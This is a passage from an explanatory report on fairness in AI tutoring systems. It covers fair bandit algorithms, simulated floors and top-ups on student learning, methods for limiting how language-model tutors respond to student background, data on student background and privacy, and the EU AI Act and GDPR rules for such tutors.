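The test has to estimate how well a new policy would have worked for students who learned under an old one. RobinHood does this by reweighting those students' records. If the old policy chose lessons A and B equally often and the new one would choose A 80% of the time, students who had lesson A count 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and those who had lesson B count 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times.

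A policy may need a lot of data to pass. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the estimated gap is 0.02 and the limit is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the scores stay within their range, requires about 9,700 students per group to show with 95% confidence that the true gap is within the limit. Margins from Student's *t*-test require only about 900 per group if the standard deviation is 0.2, but they assume the averages are roughly normally distributed. Reweighting usually raises both numbers.

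If there are too few records, a school that uses RobinHood gets no new policy and presumably keeps its old one. The old policy may be no fairer, since RobinHood's refusal to return a new one isn't evidence that the old one is fair. Metevier and colleagues prove that, under certain technical assumptions, RobinHood will find a fair policy with enough data if some policy meets the condition by some margin.

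Researchers tested the RobinHood algorithm on loans, criminal reoffending and a tutoring system, for which they ran a user study. They tried several definitions of fairness for the tutor, and RobinHood's fair policies performed competitively with those of other bandit algorithms in all three applications. They trained the tutor's policies on 80% of the study's records and evaluated them on the rest, so the evidence comes from real people's results but not from a class taught by the finished policy. The tutoring experiment also used bootstrap margins of error, which need less data but weaken the fairness guarantee because they are approximate.

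A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the work, objected that RobinHood ensures that a policy has certain statistical properties, which is not the same as being fair. For instance, a policy could satisfy the constraint in the example above by teaching both boys and girls badly. A developer could avoid this by instead setting a minimum average score for each group, using a separate condition such as *g* = 0.60 − average score.

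### Newer kinds of fair bandit

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) says that RobinHood is hard to scale to large datasets with many variables and that its strict guarantee may reduce performance too much. The paper's own method estimates both the results and the fairness condition with a "doubly robust" formula. The formula starts from a model's prediction for each student and corrects it with reweighted records, so the estimate can still be right if either the model or the weights are wrong.

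Other bandits compare individual students instead of groups. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, require similar people to have similar chances of each action. If *p*(*x*) is the chance that a person with characteristics *x* gets the action, the condition is:

|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

A tutor that ends practice at a mastery estimate of 0.95 violates this constraint, because it treats students at 0.949 and 0.951 differently. With *L* = 10, the chance of ending practice would have to rise gradually, for example from zero at an estimate of 0.90 to certainty at 1.00. Some students would therefore get the less suitable action by chance.

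The condition also slows learning when the algorithm uses many characteristics. Xue and colleagues prove that with *d* ≥ 4 characteristics, the total loss over *T* decisions can grow as fast as *T* to the power (*d* − 2)/(*d* − 1), instead of the usual √*T*. For 10,000 decisions, √*T* is 100, while the faster-growing expression is about 460 for four characteristics and 3,600 for ten. These figures leave out constants, so they show only how quickly the loss grows.

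For a tutor, the benefit may not be worth this loss. The difference in treatment is minor, since a student just below the threshold usually has to answer only one or two more questions. The condition also relies on a fair measure of similarity. If a tutor underestimates what second-language learners know, they know more than other students with the same estimate, and treating the two groups alike preserves the error.

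*Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) instead sets a minimum rate at which each user receives a task or resource. In a tutor, this could guarantee every student some help, but it would not guarantee that every student learns a minimum amount.

### The objective and the amount of help

*Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* includes a simulator that tests floors on learning itself. Each simulated class had 150 students in two equal groups and lasted 25 turns. A student's knowledge, *k*, ranged from 0 to 1 and changed on every turn:

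*k*(new) = 0.85*k* + 0.15σ(3*e* − 1.5) + 0.20*u* − *h* + random noise

In this rule, *e* is the student's engagement, *u* is the tutor's help, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In the main setting, the hindrance *h* was 0.06 for one group (the hindered group) and 0 for the other. Both groups started the same, so later gaps came from this hindrance and the tutor's decisions.

Each student also had a "disparity" score, which drifted down in the hindered group and rose with help. It was an artificial quantity, not a measure of learning. On each turn the tutor looked three turns ahead and chose the help that minimised the sum of:

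(1 − *k*) + *β* × disparity² + *u*²

With *β* = 0, the tutor's objective included only average knowledge and a penalty for giving help. With *β* = 8, it also rewarded keeping every student's disparity score near zero.

This choice made a large difference, even for a tutor that knew the simulator's equations. With *β* = 0, the hindered group finished 0.51 behind. When the researchers doubled the hindrance, the tutor stopped helping that group, and the group's knowledge fell to zero. In the earlier example, maximising the average similarly gave every help slot to the group that was ahead. With *β* = 8, the tutor overcompensated and the hindered group finished 0.20 ahead. Neither objective included the gap in knowledge between the groups.

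The amount of help also affected how much students learned. In one test, the researchers gave the tutor a learned model of its students and then removed the information that separated the groups. The altered tutor gave less help, and its students learned less. But when both tutors gave the same total help with *β* = 0, final knowledge was the same to within 0.001. With *β* = 8, removing the information still lowered average knowledge by 0.05 and widened the gap from 0.29 to 0.42. A random removal of the same size lowered knowledge more, by 0.12, so at least part of the loss may come from a cruder model rather than the missing group information.

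### Floors and a simple top-up

Hounzinhin and colleagues then built policies that tried to narrow a gap directly. Some had a floor that kept each group's predicted average knowledge at or above its level under the ordinary policy with *β* = 8. The tutor could use up to twice the ordinary amount of help. The researchers also tried a simple top-up, which kept the ordinary policy and gave extra help to the group with less knowledge. The table shows average final knowledge in the main setting.

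| Policy | Unhindered group | Hindered group | Gap | Total help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Narrow the knowledge gap, with floors | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.14 |
| Narrow the knowledge gap, no floors | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Simple top-up | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 1.14 |
| Narrow the disparity gap, with floors | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 |
| Narrow the disparity gap, no floors | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.71 |

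The top-up did as well as the more complicated policy with floors. When the researchers doubled the hindrance, the top-up did better, narrowing the gap by 0.24 compared with 0.15. A school that can tell which group is behind may therefore not need a complicated algorithm.

In this test, the students without the simulated disadvantage were the ones behind, because the ordinary policy had already overcompensated for it. The floors and the top-up therefore helped those students. The top-up does not depend on why a group is behind, but a test on a group that was behind because of a disadvantage would be closer to what schools need.

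Targeting the disparity score instead of the gap in knowledge did the most damage. Both policies that did this widened the knowledge gap, although the floor stopped the unhindered group from losing anything. Without the floor, that group's knowledge fell to 0.02. According to the simulator's equations, these students would have reached about 0.22 with no help. They ended lower because the tutor could also apply negative help, which reduces knowledge. The table counts this as help, and real tutors cannot do it, so this row exaggerates how much harm a badly chosen target could do.

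The policy with floors needed 14% more help than the ordinary policy. Hounzinhin and colleagues prove that some extra help is unavoidable if each unit of help would benefit either group equally. Moving a unit from one group to the other then lowers one average as it raises the other, so the tutor cannot narrow the gap without making someone worse off. The proof covers a single turn and a single kind of help, so it does not rule out narrowing the gap with a better explanation that takes no more time, or with a lesson that better suits the group that is behind.

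### Evidence from real students

Tutoring systems already in use apply mastery thresholds and rules such as three correct answers in a row, and some also use bandit algorithms. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) describe an online tutor that learns which hint or other help to give after a wrong answer. They used data from one million students to assess 43,000 such actions, aiming to improve learning overall.

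*Get a Head Start on Demand Pedagogical Policy Selection in Intelligent Tutoring* describes EduPlanner, which chooses between whole tutoring policies. It finds subgroups in past data and in new students' first actions, then picks a policy for each subgroup. It significantly improved learning outcomes on a probability tutor used in classrooms for more than eight years. EduPlanner personalises by subgroup but doesn't apply a fairness constraint, since nothing in the method limits how far one subgroup may fall behind another.

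No working tutor has used the floors and top-ups, but Hounzinhin and colleagues tested a related rule on past data from 30 randomised experiments, covering 21,557 students, on the online homework system ASSISTments. Each experiment compared two versions of a problem set, for example with and without a particular hint, and recorded whether students completed the assignment. The student groups were the top and bottom thirds by earlier performance, not by background.

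The researchers estimated what would have happened if a rule had chosen each student's version. The baseline rule, which gave everyone the version with the higher overall completion rate, produced rates of 63.8% for low achievers and 82.0% for high achievers. A personalised rule with floors had no detectable effect on the gap between the two groups (a change of −0.5 percentage points, 95% interval −1.5 to +0.7), but the analysis ruled out a loss of more than two points for either group. Giving everyone the experimental version would have lowered completion among low achievers by 1.5 points.

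Choosing between these versions could have narrowed the gap by only 3.6 points on average, even with a rule that used the final results to pick the version for each group that made the gap smallest in each experiment. Part of that narrowing would have come from giving high achievers the worse version. None of the experiments gave extra help to the group behind, so they cannot show whether the simulator's top-up would work in a school. Students can also complete an assignment without learning from it.

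### The argument about levelling down

In the simulator, narrowing the knowledge gap without floors reduced the hindered group's average from 0.79 to 0.70. The other group gained, so this differs from the levelling down that Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticise, in which nobody benefits.

Their argument starts from the fact that a developer can equalise two numbers by raising the lower one or lowering the higher one. Lowering is often easier, since anyone can make a model less accurate, while improving it for the group it serves worst may require new data. If a tutor becomes worse at recognising what richer students know, those students waste time on unnecessary practice and poorer students learn no more than before. A developer who picks a standard equality measure may allow this without ever having decided that it was acceptable. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" in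 their paper's subtitle.

The philosopher Derek Parfit had raised the same problem for egalitarians in general. If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would remove the inequality between them and blind people. Those who find this absurd often conclude that helping the worst off, or ensuring everyone has enough, matters rather than the size of the gap. A floor fits the aim of ensuring everyone has enough, while a top-up gives priority to those who are behind.

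Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, replies that equality is one value among several. Levelling down can be better in one respect and much worse overall, so egalitarians can refuse to do it too. He also rejects the assumption that a change can be better in some way only if it is better for someone. Many people would think it unjust if the wicked lived better than the virtuous, even if correcting this would benefit no one.

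Another reply applies especially to education. If students compete for a fixed number of university places, a student's chances depend on what the others know. A tutor that helps only richer students learn more therefore lowers poorer students' chances of a place, even though the poorer students know as much as before. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift have argued that when a good is "positional" in this way, levelling down can benefit those who are worse off. The argument is strongest for a tutor that prepares students for a competitive exam and weaker for ordinary lessons, because being able to read or calculate is useful however well other people can do it.

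A developer can favour the group that is behind without rewarding pure levelling down. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, describe objectives that give more weight to whoever is worse off. With two groups, a policy would maximise:

*w*₁ × (lower average) + *w*₂ × (higher average), with *w*₁ > *w*₂ > 0

Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the groups average 50 and 70, which gives a value of 56. Lowering the better-off group to 60 reduces the value to 53, so the policy would not do this. Moving five points from the better-off group to the worse-off group gives averages of 55 and 65 and raises the value to 58. If *w*₂ were zero, the value would depend only on the worse-off group, so averages of 50 and 70 would have the same value as averages of 50 and 60.

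The weights also determine how much one group may lose for the other's benefit. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the better-off group could lose up to 2.3 points for each point the other group gains. A school that considers this too much could choose more equal weights or add a floor for the better-off group.

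## Limiting how a language-model tutor responds to background

A language-model tutor can give two students the same exercise and the same amount of practice but different explanations. A developer can limit that difference by controlling the information the model receives about a student, testing its output, or changing its training.

### Withholding background

The simplest method is to remove the student's background from the prompt, so the model receives the exercise and the student's work but not their race or income. This stops the model from reacting to a label. For instance, when Tan and colleagues left out the description of the writer, the models had only the essay to respond to.

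But an essay can reveal a student's background. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could predict students' demographic attributes from their essays. Its scores were also more biased when it correctly identified a student's first-language background, though the study found no such link for gender. Essays that make a writer's first language obvious probably also contain more unusual phrasing, which could lower the score directly even if the model didn't act on its guess.

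*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* tested how gender affects feedback on 600 essays, either by stating the author's gender in the prompt or by swapping gendered words in the essay, such as "he" and "she". Stating the gender affected only the GPT and Llama models, whereas swapping the words changed the feedback of all six models, even though fewer than 1% of the words were gendered. Many of those words described other people, such as a friend or a parent, so the models were not necessarily guessing the writer's gender. Leaving the author's gender out of the prompt would not have prevented the changes caused by swapping words.

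Names are easier to remove than writing style. Developers should remove them because Zhao and colleagues found that names alone could change how a tutor taught.

Withholding background can also make a tutor less helpful, since a tutor that doesn't know a student's first language can't offer a translation unprompted. The developer can avoid much of this loss by telling the tutor what the student needs ("use short sentences") instead of the student's background ("speaks Spanish at home"). The model may still associate that instruction with a group if mostly second-language learners use it. Giving the tutor evidence of the student's work should also help, since concrete facts greatly reduced the effect of labels in the counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues.

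### Telling the model to ignore background

A developer can instruct the model to ignore any clues to a student's background that remain in the text. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tried this with grading in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammar errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version out of 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

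Both models still marked down the rewritten essays. Informal language lowered the average score by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered it by 1.35 and 0.90. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons showed a significant penalty, of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in Qwen's mathematics grades. A tutor that checks equations may therefore be less affected by how a student writes than one that comments on essays.

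The researchers did not run the experiment without the instruction, so the results show that bias remained but not whether the instruction reduced it. They also assigned human scores to each question rather than to each rewritten answer, so if an informal rewrite made an argument less convincing, a fair deduction would count as bias.

In *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, Nam and Demszky (2026) compared models' ratings with and without the instruction "Only consider information relevant to the task". The models rated teachers from transcripts of American mathematics lessons, and the prompt sometimes included a positive or negative statement about the teacher's experience. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the rating should have been too. On a seven-point scale for classroom management, the statements moved GPT-5's ratings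 apart by 0.37 points without the instruction and 0.45 with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference rose from 0.36 to 0.43. For instructional support, the difference fell slightly with the instruction, from 0.41 to 0.39 for GPT-5 and from 0.30 to 0.24 for Llama.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first worked better in these cases, reducing the classroom-management differences to 0.27 and 0.08. But it made GPT-5 more sensitive to whether the person asking was the teacher or a coach (0.49 instead of 0.36). The irrelevant facts also affected the reasoning, which focused on a teacher's strengths after a positive statement and on weaknesses after a negative one.

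More capable models were not reliably better at ignoring such facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched expert ratings of classroom management more closely than the small Llama models did, but the teacher's experience still shifted its ratings by 1.06 points. These results come from models rating teachers, and a tutor might respond differently to the same instruction.

### Passing on only relevant context

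A developer can filter the student's record before the model sees it, instead of relying on the model to ignore irrelevant facts. The filter passes on only the facts needed for the next teaching decision. The model might receive recent mistakes and mastery estimates when it chooses an exercise, and might also receive the student's reading settings when it words an explanation.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues with Maya, their invented calculus student, illustrates why a filter might help. Her hobby affected the model's choice of teaching strategies more (0.273) than her confidence in her own ability did (0.207). These figures are total variation distances:

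distance = ½ × Σ |*P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)|, summed over all strategies *a*

Here *P*(*a*) is strategy *a*'s share of the choices with the full profile, and *Q*(*a*) is its share after the researchers removed one fact from the profile. If the model divides its choices 40%, 30% and 30% among three strategies with the full profile, and 20%, 40% and 40% without that fact, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20, so a fifth of the choices moved to a different strategy.

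Only a few facts mattered more than Maya's hobby, such as how much she valued the task (0.287). Some of these distances may be noise, because language models vary their answers. Even two runs with the same profile would differ, and Liu and colleagues don't report by how much. If a model chose between two strategies at random, for example, two samples of 50 choices would be about 0.08 apart on average. The distance also doesn't show whether the new choices were better or worse for Maya.

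In the follow-up *Learning Context Matters*, Hatchett, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2026) compared GPT 5.2 with two calculus instructors. They created 50 artificial student profiles from published statistics on motivation and study habits. For each profile, the model chose five of 22 teaching strategies and repeated the choice 100 times. The instructors chose five strategies for each characteristic in the profiles and rated how much that characteristic should matter.

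Giving the model a profile moved its choices closer to the instructors' for all 50 students, and by at least 10% for more than half of them. A tutor with no information about motivation or study habits would lose this benefit. Even with the profile, the model put less emphasis than the instructors on student-centred strategies, such as building motivation, and more on worked examples and guided practice.

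Hatchett and colleagues then repeated the removal test with 15 relevant characteristics and eight irrelevant ones, such as having two siblings. A characteristic's effect on the model had almost no correlation with how relevant the instructors considered it (Spearman's *ρ* = 0.11, *p* = 0.61). An interest in crosswords and a preference for printed books had a noticeable effect, while critical thinking had little. More encouragingly, most of the irrelevant facts had relatively little influence.

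With only 23 characteristics, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. The instructors' judgement is also an uncertain standard, since they agreed on an average of 2.13 of their five strategies, compared with about 1.1 expected by chance. The experiment measured what the model planned to do, not how it taught, and the profiles did not include race or income.

Neither study tested a filter. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing context partly by how well it predicts learning, but this could keep family income in the profile because income predicts results. A filter meant to limit the influence of background should keep a fact only if it would change what a good teacher does next. Such a filter could still remove useful information, such as the fact that a student is anxious before an exam. Liu and colleagues have begun a pilot that compares tutors with and without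 context, and they plan to randomly vary when a tutor receives it. If they also varied which facts the tutor receives, they could measure how much learning is lost when a filter removes a fact.

### Limiting differences in paired tests

A paired test can also serve as a fairness constraint if the developer requires certain features of the response to stay nearly the same. Let *x* be the exercise and the student's answers so far, *n* the student's recorded needs, and *a* and *a′* two backgrounds. For a feature such as reading level, let *M* be its average over many responses. The condition is:

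|*M*(*x*, *n*, *a*) − *M*(*x*, *n*, *a′*)| ≤ *c*

The developer chooses a limit *c* for each feature. The tutor can still adapt to a student's recorded needs, because those needs are the same on both sides of the comparison. For example, a student who has turned on simpler wording can get it if a student from another background with the same setting would get it too.

In an invented example, a developer gives a tutor the same fractions problem and the same wrong answer 4,000 times. The student speaks English at home in half the prompts and Spanish in the other half. Neither student has a recorded need. The intervals are based on an assumed standard deviation of two grades in reading level.

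| Feature of the response | English | Spanish | Difference (95% interval) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level (school grade) | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.9 (0.8 to 1.0) | 0.5 |
| Breaks the problem into steps | 71% | 70% | 1 point (−2 to 4) | 5 points |
| Gives away the answer | 10% | 18% | 8 points (6 to 10) | 3 points |

The tutor stays within the limit for breaking down the problem but exceeds the limits for reading level and answer-giving. If the Spanish-speaking student had asked for simpler wording and the English-speaking student had not, the difference in reading level would be justified. The difference in answer-giving would not, because asking for simpler wording isn't asking for the solution. With only 200 responses per version, the interval for answer-giving would run from about 1 to 15 points, too wide to show whether the tutor had exceeded the limit.

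If the test changes only a background label, a tutor that never receives background information passes automatically. The limit is more useful when background reaches the model through clues such as a name, a remark about home or the student's writing. The developer then has to swap those clues too. Names are easy to change, but rewriting a student's words in another dialect can alter their meaning or produce a stereotype.

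The limit also doesn't cover anything the developer doesn't measure. A tutor could pass all three checks in the table while praising one group more and correcting it less. It could also close the gap in how often it gives answers by giving every student the answer 18% of the time, so the developer would need to set a maximum rate for everyone. Limiting too many features could block harmless changes, such as setting a word problem in a place the student knows.

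Zhao and colleagues' benchmark measures how often tutors break problems down and give away answers, but it doesn't enforce a limit on either. Zhao and colleagues also warn that passing their thresholds doesn't guarantee fair treatment in real classrooms. The kind of limit shown in the table is still a proposal for tutors.

### Adding fairness to the training reward

A developer who can train the model might make it less sensitive to background. In reinforcement learning, a second model, called a reward model, scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for treating paired prompts differently. They tested it on a small general-purpose assistant with four billion parameters, not a tutor.

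They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender (female or male) or race (Black or White), and sorted them into three types:

- 1,737 pairs that should get equivalent responses, such as a request for cooking instructions;
- 379 pairs where the difference matters, such as a request for notable female or male film-makers;
- 466 pairs where either approach is acceptable.

Ordinary training made the assistant more helpful but also more biased. The method compares 16 responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones, so it never compares responses across a pair of prompts. The reward model scored identical responses about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a White or male person. That advantage cancels out because every response to the prompt receives it equally. But the reward model also gave a small bonus to responses written for the group in the prompt, which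 taught the assistant to tailor its responses to race and gender.

The most successful penalty compares both sets of responses under the same prompt. Suppose *x* mentions a woman and *x′* a man. Software changes the gendered words in the responses to *x′* so that they refer to a woman, and the reward model scores them under *x*. It does the same in reverse. If *d* and *d′* are the differences in average score under the two prompts, the penalty is:

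½*d*² + ½*d′*²

If responses written for women average 6 under the woman's prompt and rewritten responses for men average 7, then *d* = −1 and this half of the penalty is 0.5. Training moves the two averages closer while still rewarding helpful responses.

The penalty slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. In a test of yes-or-no decisions, an assistant trained with a related penalty still ended with a much larger gap between groups than it had before reinforcement learning. For open-ended responses, three language models judged tone, substance, assumptions about ability and unnecessary comments about identity. The assistant given ordinary training scored lowest on all four, and the one trained with the penalty that uses rewritten responses scored highest overall. Each judge saw only one response and had to imagine the other, so this was a weaker test than a direct comparison. Doubling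 the penalty's weight further reduced the gap in yes-or-no decisions but lowered helpfulness and the judges' scores.

The model kept more of its useful adaptation when the researchers applied the penalty only to pairs that should get equivalent responses. Response quality then held steady where race or gender mattered, whereas it fell under ordinary training. For a tutor, someone would similarly have to judge when first language or disability should affect a lesson. The reward would also need to measure how well a response teaches, because a response that guides the student can otherwise get the same score as one that gives away the answer.

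*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead applies fairness constraints to the reward model. This could address the bias that Demir and colleagues found in their reward model, but the method is general and was not designed for tutoring.

The closest educational test of fairness training is Nam and Demszky's work on rating teachers. Their method generates one explanation of a rating without an irrelevant fact and one with it, then trains the model to prefer the first even when the prompt contains the fact. Earlier versions of this approach often learned to give every lesson the same rating, which removed the bias but made the ratings useless, so they also trained the model on experts' ratings.

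Across four small models, the combined method reduced the effect of a teacher's stated experience by an average of 84%. Agreement with experts improved but remained weak, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.23 for instructional support. The benefit carried over unevenly to race and gender, which the training had not included. The difference between ratings of a White woman and a Black man shrank in three models, in one case from 0.47 to 0.07 points, but grew from 0.11 to 0.24 in the fourth.

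Training against one bias can also make others worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to avoid gender stereotypes and then tested them on nine characteristics. Average results mostly improved, but on questions without enough information to answer, all three models relied more on stereotypes about physical appearance, and results for sexual orientation and disability also worsened. Zhao and colleagues found a similar shift in tutoring, where the effect of first language grew after training. A developer who trains a tutor to treat girls and boys alike therefore has to retest it for every other background variable. The tests have to include a student's first few answers, when the tutor knows little about the student beyond their background.

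## Obtaining background data and using it lawfully

Researchers can run paired tests on invented students, whose backgrounds they choose. Constraints on real groups are harder to apply because a developer who wants to limit the gap between richer and poorer students, or guarantee poorer students a minimum average, has to know or estimate which students are poor. Tutors often lack this information. For example, most students in the Eedi data had no income label.

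### Where the data come from

Schools usually record gender, disability support and language support, but rarely family income, so researchers often use eligibility for free school meals instead. This measure groups families just above the cut-off with wealthy ones and misses eligible families who never apply. Its meaning can also change. England's government announced in 2025 that every child in a household on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, would qualify from September 2026, a much broader group than before. In the United States, many schools in poor areas give free meals to everyone and no longer collect individual applications.

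Family questionnaires can supply details that schools don't have, but many families don't return them. AEQUITAS, a European project on fairness in AI, describes this problem in the Canary Islands school data that Marrero and colleagues also used. In that data, parents' education, jobs, income and country of birth come from a questionnaire that the families of 20–40% of students didn't return. The project warns that non-response may be related to low achievement, place of residence or immigrant status. Students who missed the tests or questionnaires usually came from disadvantaged homes.

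Missing answers can make a gap look smaller even if every answer received is correct. Suppose 100 richer students average 70 and 100 poorer students average 50. If 40 of the poorer students have no family data and average 40, the remaining 60 average 56.7. The measured gap is then 13.3 points instead of 20, though only a fifth of all students lack data. Developers can fill in missing values from other facts, such as test scores, but this can fail if families leave out their income because it is low.

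A postcode is an easily obtained proxy for a student's background, but it describes a neighbourhood rather than a household. A system that relies on postcodes will label richer families in deprived areas as disadvantaged and miss poor families in better-off areas.

A tutor could also infer traits from what a student writes. In the 35 dialogues simulated by Liu and colleagues, a language model identified anxiety every time, the student's underlying misconception in 91.4% of dialogues, conscientiousness in 68.6%, and language proficiency in only 60%. With so few dialogues, the true rate for language proficiency could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 74%.

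These rates may be too high for real students, because the researchers required the dialogues to display the traits. A real student may be anxious without mentioning it. The profiles also didn't include income or race, and language proficiency is not the same as first language, since many second-language learners are fluent.

### How wrong labels hide a gap

Let *a* be the share of students labelled "richer" who are actually poorer, and *b* the share labelled "poorer" who are actually richer. If the students with wrong labels are otherwise typical of their true group, the measured gap is:

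measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

The table applies this to a true gap of 20 points. The error rates are invented except in the last row, which uses the 60% accuracy from the dialogue experiment and assumes two groups of equal size.

| Source of labels | *a* | *b* | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good school records | 5% | 10% | 17 points |
| Postcode | 20% | 40% | 8 points |
| Inference with 60% accuracy | 40% | 40% | 4 points |

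A developer who set a limit of ten points and measured the gap using postcodes would approve this tutor, although the true gap is twice the limit. If the developer knew the error rates, they could recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by (1 − *a* − *b*). But this would also increase the margin of error, in the last row from two points to ten, for example.

The formula's assumption may not hold for postcodes. Poor students in rich areas may attend better schools and score higher than other poor students. The measured gap would then be larger than eight points, but part of it would reflect the neighbourhood rather than family income.

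Wrong labels do more harm when a tutor acts on them. At the error rates in the last row, a tutor that reserved extra help for students it inferred to be second-language learners would give 40% of that help to native speakers.

### Limiting access to the data

A developer can reduce the risk to students by using background data only in training or audits, so that the working tutor never receives it. Even then, the developer may not need to see individual records. Liu and colleagues plan to run their studies through SafeInsights, a research system based at Rice University. It analyses data where a school or platform already stores them, in a secure "enclave", and releases only summary results that have passed a check. A developer could learn, for example, that second-language learners averaged six points less without learning which students they were.

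Summaries can still reveal something about individuals, especially in small groups. If a school publishes a group's average before and after one student joins, anyone can calculate that student's score. Differential privacy, one of the methods Liu and colleagues are considering, prevents this by adding random noise to each result. For an average of *n* scores between 0 and 100, one student can change the result by at most 100/*n*. A standard version adds noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of:

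√2 × 100 / (*n* × ε)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection but adds more noise. With ε = 1, the noise is about 0.14 points for a group of 1,000 students but 5.7 points for a group of 25. The protection therefore makes unfairness hardest to detect in small groups.

Liu and colleagues expect stronger privacy protections to make a tutor less effective. They suggest first measuring how well a tutor teaches without privacy restrictions, then adding protections and measuring how much each one reduces its effectiveness. But the first stage would expose students to the greatest privacy risk before anyone knew whether the extra data helped.

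### Fairness without group labels

A school can also guarantee a minimum average score for groups it cannot identify. Suppose the lowest-scoring fifth of students average 45 at the end of a course. Any group that makes up at least a fifth of the students must average 45 or more, because no such group can do worse than the lowest-scoring fifth itself. If the school raises the average of the lowest fifth to 50, every group of at least that size will average 50 or more, whether the group is defined by income, first language or something nobody recorded.

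A developer can apply the same reasoning to a learner model by training it to reduce the average error among the students it predicts worst, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation. But some of those students may be guessing, and giving their answers more weight in training will not make those answers predictable.

Neither approach protects a group that makes up 2% of students unless the school applies it to the lowest 2%, where a few bad days could determine the result. They also can't show how large a gap is, since two groups could average 60 and 80 and both be well above the floor. FairWISA, the method for cognitive diagnosis, infers stand-in groups from the data, but these may not match family income or first language, so a developer would still need some real labels to check whether it had helped poorer students.

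### European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these are systems used to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education a student should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), most tutors would not count as high-risk. The Commission distinguishes ongoing feedback from evaluation that contributes to a grade or qualification, so whether a tutor is high-risk could depend on how a school uses it.

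| Use | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Adjusting difficulty and giving feedback during a course | Not high-risk |
| Practice a student chooses to do, with no recognised certificate | Not high-risk |
| End-of-unit reports that a teacher uses in deciding grades | High-risk |
| Placing new students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | High-risk |

The draft is hard to reconcile with parts of the Act. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", and a tutoring policy uses outcomes in this way. The draft also treats choosing a student's next training module as assessing the appropriate level of education. A tutor might therefore be high-risk if it chooses whole modules but not if it chooses only exercises.

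The duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. From December 2027, some organisations will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

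#### Sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. It has stricter rules for "special categories", which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Gender, family income and first language are not on the list. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact, so they may apply to first language if it reveals ethnic origin.

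Originally, the AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for using special-category data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this rule from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to schools that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems. The developer of an ordinary tutor can therefore use data on ethnicity to look for bias, where this is strictly necessary, but Article 4a doesn't oblige the developer to look. Six conditions apply:

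- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
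- its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions are easier to meet in audits than in everyday use. A tutor with a different mastery threshold for each ethnic group would need students' ethnicity for every decision, which is hard to do if the data must be deleted after a correction. Deletion also complicates repeated audits, because a developer who updates the tutor may have to collect the data again.

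The ban on access by other parties could be a problem when a school knows its students' ethnicity and a company owns the tutor. Article 4a allows the school to run the audit itself, and a secure enclave might let it do so without giving the company any individual records.

The GDPR may also change. EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It would let developers train and run AI systems on personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest", according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). This isn't law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Under the present GDPR, a legitimate interest alone doesn't permit the use of special-category data.

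#### Inferring emotions

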